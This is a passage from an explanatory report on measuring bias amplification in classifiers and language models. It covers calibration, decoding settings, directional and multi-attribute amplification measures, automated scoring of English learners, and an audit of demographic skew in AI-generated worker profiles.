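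When the base rate is about 0.03, small errors in the raw probabilities can add up to a 14% overcount. The probabilities looked well calibrated by the usual measure, since the average gap between stated and observed rates was only 0.012. Yeste and Rosso removed the overcount with Platt scaling, which fits a simple correction to the probabilities using labelled cases kept out of training.

The recalibrated average and the matched thresholds both relied on the test sentences resembling those labelled cases. When the sentences came from a single source language, the matched thresholds missed the total by 16.5% on average. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) similarly notes that whether averaging probabilities works better than counting labels depends on the problem and on the quality of the probabilities.

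An audit should count the output that people act on. If a bank approves or rejects applicants by applying a threshold to a model's scores, the resulting hard predictions determine who gets a loan, so the evaluator should count those. A researcher estimating how common a value is in the news doesn't need to classify each sentence and can average recalibrated probabilities.

### Generated text

Evaluators of language models should generate answers with the same settings that users get. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next word, and sampling rarely produces the same text. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the top word has a probability of 0.45 at every step. Over ten steps, a sampled text would match the greedy one about once in 3,000 tries.

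Greedy decoding can even exaggerate an answer that isn't the model's most probable one. Suppose a model completing "She works as a" starts with "software" 60% of the time and "teacher" 40% of the time. After "software", it continues with "engineer" 55% of the time and "developer" 45%. Sampling would give "teacher" in 40% of answers, "software engineer" in 33% and "software developer" in 27%. Greedy decoding would give "software engineer" every time.

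Sampling word by word exactly reproduces the model's distribution over whole answers, but many programs first discard unlikely words. Nucleus sampling, for example, draws only from the most probable words that together reach a set share of the total probability, such as 90%. If three answers have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, this removes the third and raises the first to about 78%. Some amplification can therefore come from the sampling settings alone.

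Taori and Hashimoto generated text from GPT-2 small, an early language model, using nucleus sampling and beam search, which looks for a highly probable text by following several candidates at once. Before any retraining on its own outputs, the model produced an average of 0.4 quotation marks per text with nucleus sampling and 2.5 with beam search, where the quotation marks were a symptom of repetitive text. But both methods produced toxic text 14.5% of the time, compared with 23% in the dataset. Sampling can only reproduce a rate that the model has learned. A language model can also state percentages when asked, but these may not match the distribution of its sampled answers.

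### When the probabilities are skewed too

*Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (Jia, Meng and colleagues, 2020) found that a model's averaged probabilities did not match the base rate, so picking the most likely label cannot be the only cause of amplification. The paper used imSitu, a collection of images labelled with an activity and the people and objects involved. imSitu was one of the datasets behind the 2017 finding that models exaggerate links between gender and activity.

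For each activity, they calculated the share of men among the people whose gender the model predicted. They calculated it once from the model's top predictions and once by adding up its probabilities, then compared both results with the share in the training labels. They counted a difference of more than 5 percentage points in either direction as a violated constraint.

| | Violated constraints | Average amplification |
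|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 109 | 3.2 points |
| Top predictions | 173 | 9.7 points |

About half of the activities showed marked amplification in the probabilities. This surprised Jia and colleagues, because the training method should make the probabilities fit the observed shares. Calibrated probabilities would have matched the shares in the test images, so the 3.2-point amplification suggests miscalibration, though differences between the training and test images may account for part of it.

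Jia and colleagues suspected overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. As their model overfitted, its probabilities became more extreme. In the ten-applicant example, increasing the 80% to 95% and the 60% to 85% would raise the average from 70% to 90%, most of the way to the hard count of 100%. But they did not test this explanation and left the cause open.

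Hall and colleagues later found only a weak relation between overconfidence and association amplification in the hard predictions of image classifiers. As they made the models larger, amplification at first fell while overconfidence rose, and then both rose. As they reduced the training data, overconfidence kept rising, but amplification rose and then fell.

Extreme overfitting can make even hard predictions behave like samples. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) took a set of animal and object pictures and changed the label of 30% of the cats from "animal" to "object". They then trained a network to sort the pictures until it made no errors on the training set. The most accurate answer for every new cat was still "animal", but the network labeled roughly 30% of them "object", matching the rate in its training data.

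Nakkiran and Bansal found similar behaviour in decision trees and other methods, and proved it for the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new case the label of the most similar training case. This rule is fixed, but its outputs can resemble sampling. If 30% of the cats in the training set are labelled "object", about 30% of new cats will have one of those cats as their nearest neighbour and will also be labelled "object".

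Taori and Hashimoto also found that deliberately overfitting GPT-2 made its beam-search text behave much more like sampled text. These results show that overfitting does not always increase amplification. However, they concern models that fit their training data almost perfectly, which many language models do not, so Jia and colleagues' explanation could still hold when overfitting is milder.

### Separating the two causes

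Hard choices thus account for part of the gap and miscalibrated probabilities for the rest. A first estimate of each part comes from splitting B in two:

B = (hard-prediction rate − average probability) + (average probability − base rate)

For Jia and colleagues' model, this gives 9.7 = 6.5 + 3.2 points. The parts can have opposite signs. In Yeste and Rosso's study, the raw probabilities overstated the number of value mentions by 14%. Applying the default threshold then removed mentions equal to 53% of the true total, which left the count 39% too low.

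This split can mislead, because correcting the probabilities may not change the hard predictions. The overconfident loan model, for example, gives probabilities of 95% and 85%. Its average is 90% and its hard count is 100%, so the formula attributes 10 points to hard choices and 20 to miscalibration. But if the evaluator corrected the probabilities to 80% and 60%, all ten applicants would still be above the threshold, and the hard count would still be 30 points too high.

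A better test is to recalibrate the probabilities on unseen labelled cases, check them bucket by bucket on a separate set of unseen cases, and reapply the original decision rule. The gap that remains comes from turning probabilities into single choices, and the change in the gap shows the effect of miscalibration.

Jia and colleagues did something close to this. When they adjusted the probabilities to remove nearly all the amplification in them, the average amplification in the top predictions fell from 9.7 to 6.7 points. This suggests that taking only the top prediction caused about two thirds of the original amplification. The estimate is approximate because they adjusted the overall gender shares for each activity rather than calibrating the probabilities case by case.

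The test requires access to the probabilities. If a language model samples its answers, an evaluator can estimate the probabilities by repeating each request many times, as long as the sampling settings do not discard unlikely words.

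## Measuring amplification between groups and predicted labels

An evaluator measures association amplification by counting how often each answer occurs with each group, in both the reference data and the model's predictions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues proposed a measure for this in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), while studying image models that predict both a person's gender and what is going on in the picture.

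### The 2017 measure

Zhao and colleagues start with a bias score, which is a group's share of the cases with a given label. For a label o and a group g,

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

where c(o, g) is the number of images that show both, and the sum runs over all groups. In the training images of imSitu, the collection of labelled activities that Jia and colleagues also used, women were 67% of the people cooking, so b(cooking, woman) was 0.67. In the model's predictions for new images it was 0.84, an increase of 0.17. The paper's abstract describes the same change as a gap between women and men that grew from over 33% to 68%.

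The mean amplification combines these changes across labels:

mean amplification = (1/|O|) × Σ [b̃(o, g) − b*(o, g)], summed over pairs with b*(o, g) > 1/|G|

Here b* is computed from the training labels and b̃ from the predictions, while |O| is the number of labels and |G| is the number of groups. With two genders, 1/|G| is 0.5, so the formula takes the majority gender for each activity and averages how much its share rises from the training labels to the predictions. The new images need no human labels, provided they come from the same distribution as the training images.

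Zhao and colleagues applied the measure to two image collections, imSitu and COCO. They kept 212 human activities from imSitu, with about 60,000 images. COCO has photographs of everyday scenes with labels for objects but not gender, so the researchers took gender from the captions and removed any image whose captions mentioned both a man and a woman. They kept the 66 objects that appeared often enough with people.

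| | imSitu activities | COCO objects |
|---|---|---|
| Labels with a male majority in training | 64.6% | 86.6% |
| Labels whose skew grew | 45.75% | 65.67% |
| Mean amplification | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| Mean amplification where one gender exceeded 70% in training | 0.072 | 0.081 |

These results come from development images, which the researchers kept apart from the training set. On a further set of test images the means were 0.042 and 0.040. (One table in the paper gives 0.032 instead of 0.036 for the COCO development images.)

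Fewer than half of the imSitu activities became more skewed, so the average of 0.050 reflects large increases in some activities rather than a small increase in all of them. The share of men among people serving fell from 40% in the training images to 12% in the predictions, while their share among people tuning something, such as an instrument or engine, rose from 88% to 100%. Zhao and colleagues also proposed an algorithm that roughly halves the amplification.

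### Three faults in the formula

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, showed that this average can miss amplification or even give it the wrong sign.

One fault is that the formula counts only groups whose share of a label exceeds 1/|G|. Wang and Russakovsky give an example with three groups. If the label is "painting", their numbers are:

| | Painting | Not painting | Predicted to be painting |
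|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Group 2 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

The model has exaggerated the low rate in Group 2 and the high rate in Group 3. But the measure is zero, because only Group 1 has more than a third of the painters, and it has 40 out of 70 both before and after.

Even with only Groups 1 and 2, two models that each make ten errors in the direction of the existing skew can get different amplification scores. A model that misses all 10 painters in Group 2 raises Group 1's share of painting predictions from 40/50 to 40/40, an amplification of 0.20. A model that instead wrongly predicts painting for the 10 non-painters in Group 1 raises the share from 40/50 to 50/60, an amplification of only 0.033.

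The formula also fails to separate a group's size from its association with a label. Suppose 30 of 90 people in one group paint and 20 of 30 in another. The larger group makes up 60% of the painters, so the formula counts painting as skewed towards that group, although its members are half as likely to paint. A model that predicts painting for everyone in the smaller group and nobody in the larger one exaggerates the difference as much as possible, but its score is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, which looks like a large reduction in bias.

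This happened with ovens in COCO, which has about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appeared in 56% of the images with ovens, so the formula classed ovens as male. But if gender and ovens were unrelated, men would have appeared in about 70% of those images, so ovens were associated with women. The model strengthened that association by predicting men with ovens less often, and the measured change was −0.10.

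The third problem is that the formula uses only predictions, for both gender and the label, so it cannot separate errors in one from errors in the other. Men's share of keyboard images in COCO rose from 70% in training to 83% in the predictions. The model could have over-predicted keyboards in images of men, or over-predicted men in images with keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky checked each possibility against the true labels. The model predicted keyboards in 0.20% of the images of men, below the true rate of 0.32%. In images that contained a keyboard, it labelled 78% of the people as men, when 70% were. The error was in predicting gender, so a developer who worked on keyboard detection would have been working on the wrong part of the model.

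### The directional measure

Wang and Russakovsky's replacement keeps the two kinds of mistake apart. They write A for membership of a group and T for a label, which they call a task, and a hat marks a prediction. The measure is

BiasAmp = (1/(|A||T|)) × Σ [yΔ + (1 − y)(−Δ)]

where the sum covers every pair of a group and a label, and |A| and |T| are the numbers of groups and labels. The term y is 1 if the group and the label occur together more often than chance would produce, which means P(A, T) > P(A)P(T), and 0 otherwise. The term Δ is the change from the data to the predictions, and it has two versions:

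- Group-to-label (A→T): Δ = P(T̂ | A) − P(T | A), the change in how often people in a given group receive the label.
- Label-to-group (T→A): Δ = P(Â | T) − P(A | T), the change in how often the model assigns people with a given label to the group.

The formula counts a rise as amplification for a positively associated pair and reverses the sign for a negatively associated pair, so that a fall counts instead. It covers every group and allows for differences in group size. The group-to-label score is 0.178 in the three-group example, 0.333 in the example where the older formula gave −0.6, and 0.10 for each of the two models that made ten mistakes.

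Wang and Russakovsky illustrate their argument with 40 women, of whom 30 are painting, and 40 men, of whom 10 are. Suppose a model identifies everyone's gender correctly and predicts painting for 36 women and 6 men:

| | People | Painting | Predicted to be painting | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40 | 30 (75%) | 36 (90%) | +15 points |
| Men | 40 | 10 (25%) | 6 (15%) | −10 points |
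| All | 80 | 40 (50%) | 42 (52.5%) | +2.5 points |

The overall rate has hardly moved. Under the 2017 measure, women's share of the painters rises from 30/40 = 0.750 to 36/42 = 0.857, an amplification of 0.107. The directional measure takes three steps:

1. Women who paint are 30/80 = 0.375 of the sample. Chance alone would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so women are positively associated with painting. Men who paint are 0.125 of the sample, so men are negatively associated with it.
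2. The rate among women changes by +0.15, which counts as it stands. The rate among men changes by −0.10, which the sign reversal turns into +0.10.
3. The average over two groups and one label is (0.15 + 0.10)/2 = 0.125.

The gap between women and men has grown from 50 to 75 percentage points. The measure that Wang and colleagues use for exam scores would equal that increase, 0.25. This is double the directional score because the measure adds the two shifts instead of averaging them.

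Suppose the model finds all 40 painters but labels 36 of them as women and 4 as men. Women's share of the true painters rises from 0.75 to 0.90 and men's falls from 0.25 to 0.10, so the label-to-group score is 0.15. The group-to-label score is zero because the painting predictions are right for both genders. The 2017 measure would also be 0.15, but it would not show that the gender predictions caused the amplification.

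Common fairness measures are less suited to this purpose. For example, two models could each make six mistakes about women and none about men, with one predicting painting for 36 women and the other for 24. Their accuracy would be the same, since both are correct for 85% of women and 100% of men. Their directional scores would be 0.075 and −0.075, because the first model widens the gap between the genders and the second narrows it.

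### What each direction means for a developer

A high group-to-label score means the model's predictions about the activity or object depend too much on who is in the picture, so a developer should examine those predictions. If the label-to-group score is high, the developer should examine the gender predictions, which may rely on the surroundings. The arrows show which variable the calculation holds fixed, and Wang and Russakovsky say they do not imply causation.

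The researchers checked that the two scores work as intended by training models on COCO images with the people covered. When less of a person is visible, gender should have less influence on the predicted objects, and the objects should have more influence on the predicted gender.

| | Original images | Noisy mask over people | Full mask over people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 measure | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
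| Group-to-label | 0.001 | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Label-to-group | 0.027 | 0.043 | 0.049 |

Both directional scores moved as expected. Someone using only the 2017 measure would have concluded that hiding people made the bias worse, and would have missed that one part of it had shrunk.

A correction aimed at one direction of amplification can worsen the other. Equalizer, an image-captioning system, was designed to choose gendered words more accurately. Wang and Russakovsky found that it lowered label-to-group amplification but raised group-to-label amplification for some objects. For one photograph, an ordinary captioning model described a man riding a motorcycle with a dog on the back. Equalizer correctly wrote "woman" but described her as on a bench next to the dog. If an application doesn't need to state gender, its developer can remove label-to-group amplification entirely by replacing "man"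 and "woman" with "person".

The directional measure requires more information than the 2017 one. An evaluator needs each person's true group in the test data to compute the group-to-label score, and the true activities or objects to compute the label-to-group score.

Measured amplification also depends on the choice of reference distribution. Wang and Russakovsky used a language model called FitBERT to fill in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations. Label-to-group amplification was 0.137 with equal use of "he" and "she" as the reference, 0.037 with the rates in English Wikipedia, and −0.125 with US labour statistics, although the model's outputs were the same each time. The model also favoured "he" in general, which exaggerated the skew in male-dominated occupations and reduced it in female-dominated ones. The negative figure doesn't show this, so an evaluator should report the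 overall rates beside the association score. The same applies to COCO, where Wang and Russakovsky removed nearly all of the amplification under the 2017 measure by adjusting the threshold for predicting "man".

### Variation between training runs

Two models trained the same way on the same data can be equally accurate but differ in amplification. Training starts from random weights and rewards accuracy, so other properties can vary between runs.

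Wang and Russakovsky measured group-to-label amplification by gender on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained three kinds of image network five times each to predict whether a face was young or had a big nose. The networks ranked consistently on accuracy, but the 95% confidence intervals for amplification overlapped, so they could not tell which network amplified least. Changing the balance of the training images, such as the ratio of young women to young men, affected amplification enough to be distinguished from the variation between runs.

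A single training run is weak evidence that one design amplifies more than another, because scores can vary between runs. Of 48 fairness papers that Wang and Russakovsky surveyed, 25 reported a fairness result without error bars. An evaluator who has only a finished model can use bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the test cases with replacement and recomputing the score each time. This shows how much the score depends on the particular test cases, but not how much it would change with another training run.

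### Several attributes at once

Gender can have one association with each of two labels and the opposite association with their combination. In imSitu, men are the majority of people unloading things and the majority of people indoors, but women are the majority of people unloading things indoors. The men are mostly unloading packages outside, and the women laundry or dishes inside. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, therefore extended both the 2017 measure and the directional one to combinations of labels. (Their lead author is Dora Zhao, while Jieyu Zhao led the 2017 study.)

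The extended measures compute the bias score for every combination of labels that occurs with every group, then average the changes. To show what single-label measures can miss, the researchers divided a set of handwritten digits into two arbitrary groups and turned some corner pixels white. Each white corner was equally common in both groups, but certain combinations were not. One group had 80% of the images with white top-left and bottom-left corners, and its share rose to 92% in the trained models' predictions. For the top-right and bottom-left corners, the share rose from 80% to 99%. All the single-label measures were zero, while the extension of the 2017 measure gave 9.2 percentage points.

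Zhao, Andrews and Xiang also average the absolute changes, so that increases and decreases don't cancel out. In another experiment with the digits, one corner's score rose by 0.61 and another's fell by 0.60, and the ordinary average was close to zero. On a gender-balanced version of imSitu, which contains real images, the label-to-group score for single labels was 0.7 points with signs and 11.9 points without them.

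A score that ignores signs can't distinguish amplification from a reduction in bias. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, give an example from COCO in which the directional measure was −0.023, a reduction, and the multi-attribute version was 0.151. *Men Also Do Laundry* defends counting both amplification and reduction, since a reduction can also do harm. For example, women are 52% of the people typing in imSitu, and a model that predicted them less often would make them less visible in that activity. The paper recommends reporting the signed and absolute figures together.

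### Combinations with few examples

The 66 COCO objects can form 2,145 pairs, and many of those pairs appear in only a handful of photographs, which leaves little data for measuring amplification on combinations. If a pair appears in three images, changing the predicted gender in one of them moves that pair's score by 33 percentage points.

Absolute values make this worse because random differences can no longer cancel. Suppose women appear in 60% of the training images with some combination, and the test set contains five such images drawn from the same population. Even if a classifier labels all five correctly, the share of women among the images it labels with that combination will differ from 60% by about 17 points on average, just because of which images were drawn. With 500 test images, the average difference would be under 2 points. If most combinations were rare, a perfect model would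 therefore appear to have a substantial bias.

Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, propose two remedies. A minimum-support rule leaves out combinations with too few training examples, and a weighted version gives common combinations more influence. They tried both on COCO with a plain model and two models that researchers had trained to rely less on biased cues. The results under the minimum-support rule were:

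| Model | All combinations | Combinations with enough examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| BAdd, an earlier mitigation method | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| GMBM, Dwivedi and colleagues' own method | 7.9 | 0.7 |

The three models look similar when every combination is included, but they differ greatly when the rare ones are left out. Excluding those hardly changed the plain model's average, but it reduced the variance of the model's scores across combinations from 628.5 to 96.3. An evaluator who excludes rare combinations should state the minimum count and how many combinations were excluded. The average should cover only the remaining combinations, because counting the excluded ones as zeros would artificially lower the score.

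Minimum support does not help when the test data have different rates from the training data. Dwivedi and colleagues trained models on digits whose colours nearly always indicated the digit, and tested them on digits with a different pattern of colours. In the most extreme version, the plain model was 25.5% accurate and GMBM was 74.6% accurate, yet GMBM had the higher multi-attribute score, 26.7 compared with 14.5. A model that recognises the digits follows the rates in the test set, and the measure counts its departure from the training rates as bias.

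Their alternative, Scaled Bias Amplification, compares predictions with the true labels of the same test images. On the digits, it gave 1.07 for the plain model and 0.32 for GMBM, in line with their accuracy. Using the test labels as the reference is a sound solution to that problem, but the scaling is more doubtful. The formula multiplies each difference by roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of test images with the attribute, so an attribute with 4 images gets ten times the weight of one with 400. This emphasizes rare attributes, as Dwivedi and colleagues intend, but gives the most weight to the noisiest estimates.

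### Cues that nobody labelled

Balancing the groups in a dataset can stop the measures from detecting association amplification without removing it from the model. Suppose women are half of the people cooking in the training images, but the women tend to wear hairnets and the men do not. Even if the dataset has no label for hairnets, the model can learn to associate them with women and cooking.

The directional measure is zero in such a case. With balanced data, neither gender is positively associated with cooking, so y is 0 for both. If the model then labels 60% of the cooks as women, the changes are +10 points for women and −10 for men. The formula reverses the sign of each change, and the two add up to zero.

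Tokas and colleagues confirmed this with 6,156 COCO images, balanced by gender for each of 12 objects. They gradually covered the people in the images so that the model had to rely on the background to predict gender. The directional measure stayed at zero, even though the model increasingly used unlabelled objects such as skis and ski poles.

Their own measure, Directional Predictability Amplification, asks how well one variable predicts another. For the group-to-label direction, the evaluator trains a small auxiliary model to guess the true label from the person's group, and another to guess the main model's predicted label from the group. If their success scores are D and M, then

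DPA = (M − D)/(M + D)

which lies between −1 and 1. Before comparing them, the evaluator adds random errors to the true labels until they are as inaccurate as the model's predictions, so that ordinary mistakes do not affect the result. The label-to-group version works the same way with the roles exchanged. On the balanced COCO images, that score rose from 0.023 with the people visible to 0.104 with them fully covered.

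Under DPA, data are unbiased only when every combination of group and label is equally common, which makes it a poor choice for some tasks. Tokas and colleagues give the example of 200 men and 100 women applying for a job, with 50 men and 25 women hired. The hiring rate is 25% for both, so the directional measure shows no bias in the data. DPA does show bias, because the four combinations of gender and outcome are not equally common, and it may then understate the bias the model adds. They recommend the directional measure for cases like this one. DPA also gives one total for each direction, so amplification for one label can cancel a reduction for another.

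### Automated scoring of English learners

Wang and colleagues applied the group-to-label idea to exam scoring, with a top score as the label. They used eighth graders' answers to five questions from the California Science Test. Human raters had scored each answer 0, 1 or 2. Each question had about 200,000 answers, about 30,000 of them from English learners. On a typical question in the test, under 4% of English learners got a 2.

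Most questions have far fewer answers than these five. To imitate that shortage, the researchers trained BERT, an early language model, on only 1% of the available training answers, about 1,400 per question. If that sample matched the proportions in the full data, only about 5 to 26 of those answers would have been top-scoring answers from learners. They trained the model ten times for each question, with different random starting points. The test sets were still large enough for reliable measurement.

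The gap in top scores between fluent students and learners was wider in the model's scores than in the human ones on all five questions, by 0.73 to 1.56 percentage points (1.19 on average). These increases were small in absolute terms and widened the existing gap by about 3% to 9%, but were statistically significant for every question.

To connect the wider gap with particular mistakes, Wang and colleagues sorted the terms of their measure by type of error, with false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) as shares of all students in each group:

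amplification = (FP for fluent students − FP for learners) + (FN for learners − FN for fluent students)

An evaluator should compute both brackets because different errors can produce the same totals. In the painting example, the model's predictions for 36 women and 6 men could come from wrongly adding 6 women and missing 4 men. False positives would then account for 0.15 of the 0.25 widening, and false negatives for 0.10. The model could also have wrongly added 8 women and 3 men while missing 2 women and 7 men, in which case each kind of error would account for 0.125.

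Wang and colleagues argue that their model makes both kinds of mistake because it learns what a good answer looks like mainly from fluent students. But they report only the total for each question, not its two parts. Feser and Tschisgale (2026), in *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations*, provide some support for the extra false negatives among learners. They ran 11 automated scorers, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, on 116 physics explanations by German ninth-graders and compared the results with an expert's scores. Each one-point drop in language quality, on a scale from 0 to 4, was associated with 1.3 to 3.9 times higher odds that the scorer would underrate the student's understanding. The association had the same direction for all 11 scorers but was not always statistically significant. They found no similarly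 consistent tendency to overrate well-written answers. The study rated writing quality and did not compare learners with fluent speakers, so it is only indirect evidence about the Californian result.

To reduce the amplification, Wang and colleagues created more examples of good answers in learners' English. Their method, BRIDGE, uses the language model GPT-4o to combine the scientific content of a fluent student's top-scoring answer with the style of a real answer by a learner. A second model then discards results that don't resemble authentic student writing. The researchers added 20 of these answers to the training data for each question and compared the effect with three other ways of adding 20 top-scoring answers from learners. The table gives the amplification in percentage points:

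| Question | Nothing added | Real answers | Repeated answers | Paraphrased answers | BRIDGE answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.82 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 0.50 |

Across the five questions, BRIDGE lowered average amplification from 1.19 to 0.67 points, with almost no change in accuracy. Repeating or paraphrasing the few available answers reduced it little or not at all. No method helped on question 4, where amplification rose slightly even with real answers. The scores also varied quite a bit between training runs, so BRIDGE's apparent advantage over real answers is uncertain.

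Wang and colleagues interpret the −0.14 on question 1 as a sign that the model no longer underrates strong learners. But under their formula, amplification falls when the model gives top scores to more of the learners' answers, whether those answers are good or weak. Training on extra top-scoring answers in learners' English could raise the scores of either kind, and only separate counts of false positives and false negatives among learners would show which had happened.

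## Measuring amplification in generated people and simulated survey answers

When a language model invents a nurse or answers a poll as a 45-year-old voter, no single answer is correct. An evaluator can still measure amplification by making the same request many times and comparing the distribution of answers with that of the population they should reflect.

### Counting repeated answers

The procedure has four steps:

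1. Fix the wording of the request, the version of the model and the sampling settings.
2. Send the request many times, each time in a new conversation. Within one conversation, the model's earlier answers can influence the later ones.
3. Tally the answers, including refusals and answers that the software cannot read.
4. Compare the tally with a reference distribution that uses the same categories.

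Suppose an evaluator asks a model 200 times to describe a commuter in some city and records how each one gets to work. The reference figures come from an invented travel survey:

| Way to work | Reference | Model's answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 50% | 140 (70%) | +20 |
| Bus | 30% | 50 (25%) | −5 |
| Bicycle | 15% | 10 (5%) | −10 |
| On foot | 5% | 0 (0%) | −5 |

Three measures summarise this table. The top-1 share is how often the most common answer appears, here 70% for the model and 50% for the city.

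The total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences, is (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.05)/2 = 0.20. A fifth of the answers, 40 of the 200, would therefore have to change for the tally to match the reference.

Entropy measures how widely answers are spread. If p is the share of an answer, then

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where answers that never occur count as zero. For the model, H = 0.36 + 0.50 + 0.22 = 1.08 bits, and for the city it is 1.65. Four equally common answers would give the maximum of 2 bits, and a single repeated answer would give 0.

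Entropy and top-1 share don't depend on which answer is most common. If 70% of the model's commuters had walked to work and none had gone by car, both measures would be unchanged, but the total variation distance would rise to 0.65. Total variation distance doesn't show whether the model overstates or understates the most common answer. It would also be 0.20 if the model had moved 20% of the commuters from cars to buses, which would understate the most common answer. An evaluator should therefore publish the shares along with any summary.

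Another 200 requests would produce a slightly different tally. The standard error of a share p among n answers is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 70% of 200 answers, that is about 3.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 64% to 76%. Halving the error takes four times as many answers. Chance also inflates total variation distance, because it can never be negative. With 200 answers, a model that sampled perfectly from the commuter reference would still score about 0.04 on average.

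These figures cover only sampling randomness. Repeating one prompt more times doesn't show how another wording would change the results. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, reversed the order of the answer options in US survey questions. About 10% of the answers from two Claude models changed, compared with 1% to 3% when the same prompt was rerun. An audit with ten wordings and 100 answers to each is usually more informative than one with 1,000 answers to a single wording.

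### The modal worker audit

van der Linden and colleagues used this procedure on a large scale. They asked four models to "Generate a profile for" a worker in each of 41 occupations in the United States. Each profile had a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and a short biography. For every occupation they collected 10,000 profiles from each of GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium, and 1,000 from DeepSeek V3.1, always in separate conversations and with the default settings. They put the total at over 1.5 million, though these numbers add up to about 1.27 million. The reference was the BLS figures for 2023.

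With 10,000 answers, the standard error for a 70% share is less than half a percentage point, so chance explains very little of the result. The main uncertainty comes from using a single prompt.

The audit's title, *Generating the Modal Worker*, refers to the mode, the most common value in a distribution. The models mostly gave every worker in an occupation the same gender. Gender entropy is 1 bit for an occupation split evenly between men and women, and 0.08 bits for one shown as 99% women. The models differed more from one another on race and ethnicity, but their workers were still more concentrated in one group than the real workforce. Gemini spread ethnicity more widely than the other three, except in strongly stereotyped occupations such as housekeeper and cook.

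Housekeepers were among the most extreme cases. Across the four models, the Hispanic share was about 48 percentage points above the official figure, and GPT-4 made nearly every housekeeper a Hispanic woman. Hispanic workers are a large group in the occupation, but since a share cannot exceed 100%, their official share must be around half or less.

A model can produce highly concentrated outputs by reversing the real majority as well as by exaggerating it. In 27 of 164 model-occupation pairs (16%), drawn from four models and 41 occupations, the gender that the model produced most often was the minority in the workforce. If women are 40% of an occupation's workers but 95% of its generated profiles, the top-1 share rises from 60% to 95%, but the majority has switched from men to women. An audit that reported only entropy or top-1 share would not distinguish this reversal from amplification.

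In the occupations that could be compared, the median pay gap between men and women in the profiles was zero for every model, while official statistics showed men earning a median of about $7,000 a year more. A set of profiles can therefore exaggerate one inequality while omitting another, so an evaluator has to check each attribute separately.

### Separating a uniform shift from exaggeration

To tell uniform over- or underrepresentation from stereotype exaggeration, van der Linden and colleagues fit a curve across occupations. For women, the curve has the form

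share in profiles = 1 / (1 + e^(−[α + β(x − m)]))

where x is women's real share of an occupation and m is the median of those shares, about 0.36. The intercept α sets the height of the curve at the median occupation, and the difference between that height and m is the uniform shift. The slope β sets how steeply the curve rises, which indicates exaggeration. A straight line would be simpler, but a steep one would predict shares below 0% or above 100%.

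For all four models together, α is −0.85 and β is 13.26. Putting these values into the formula gives:

| Women's real share of the occupation | Fitted share in the profiles |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 36% | 30% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 90% | Almost 100% |

The shift is therefore 30 − 36 = −6 percentage points. The audit reports an overall slope of 1.17 and classes it as a small exaggeration; a slope of 1 would mean that differences between occupations keep their real size. That label understates the exaggeration in the middle of the curve, where a 14-point rise in the real share corresponds to a 43-point rise in the profiles. The overall slope is lower because the curve has to flatten near 0% and 100%.

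A shift of −6 suggests that the models underrepresent women, but the plain average of the differences across occupations shows women slightly overrepresented. Both figures can be right because the shift is the height of the fitted curve at the median occupation only. The curve crosses the line of perfect accuracy at about 39% women, just above the median. In many occupations with a higher share of women than that, the profiles contain too many women, and these surpluses count towards the average but not the shift.

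The sign of the shift also depends on how the researchers fit the curve. Their main results use robust regression, which gives less weight to occupations far from the curve. For Gemini, this gives a fitted share of women of 28% at the median occupation, while an ordinary fit gives 37%, slightly above the real share. When the researchers fit each model separately, the shift is positive for GPT-4 (10.7 points), DeepSeek (9.1) and Mistral (6.9), and negative only for Gemini (−7.6). The combined figure of −6 therefore describes most of the models poorly. The finding that the models exaggerate gender majorities is better supported, since all four curves have the same S shape.

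For race and ethnicity, the average differences and the shifts agree in sign:

| Group | Average difference from official share, in points | Shift at the median occupation, in points | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −31 | −32.1 | 2.13 |
| Black | −9 | −10.8 | 0.11 |
| Hispanic | +17 | +9.4 | 1.43 |
| Asian | +12 | +3.4 | 3.10 |

The slope for Black workers is far below 1 because the profiles include almost no Black workers in most occupations, so their share can vary little. At the median occupation, they are about 11% of the workforce, but their fitted share in the profiles is 0.3%. Van der Linden and colleagues call this near-erasure, with exceptions in a few jobs such as security guard and bus driver. A slope this low would normally mean that the models understate differences between occupations, so an evaluator should always read it together with the shift.

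Part of the shortfall of white workers comes from how workers are labeled. The official figures can count a worker as both Hispanic and white, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The prompt also allowed several labels, but the models gave more than one to under 1% of the profiles. A worker counted in both groups in the statistics would usually appear in the profiles as Hispanic only. This is also why the four average differences add up to −11 rather than roughly zero. The difference in labeling can't explain the largest gaps, such as the one for biologists, where the Asian share in Mistral's profiles was 87 percentage points higher than in the statistics.

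The four models come from companies in the United States, China and France. Van der Linden and colleagues take the models' agreement as a sign of shared sources, such as similar training data. But all four received the same prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that shared sensitivity to its wording could explain some of the agreement.

### Invented patients

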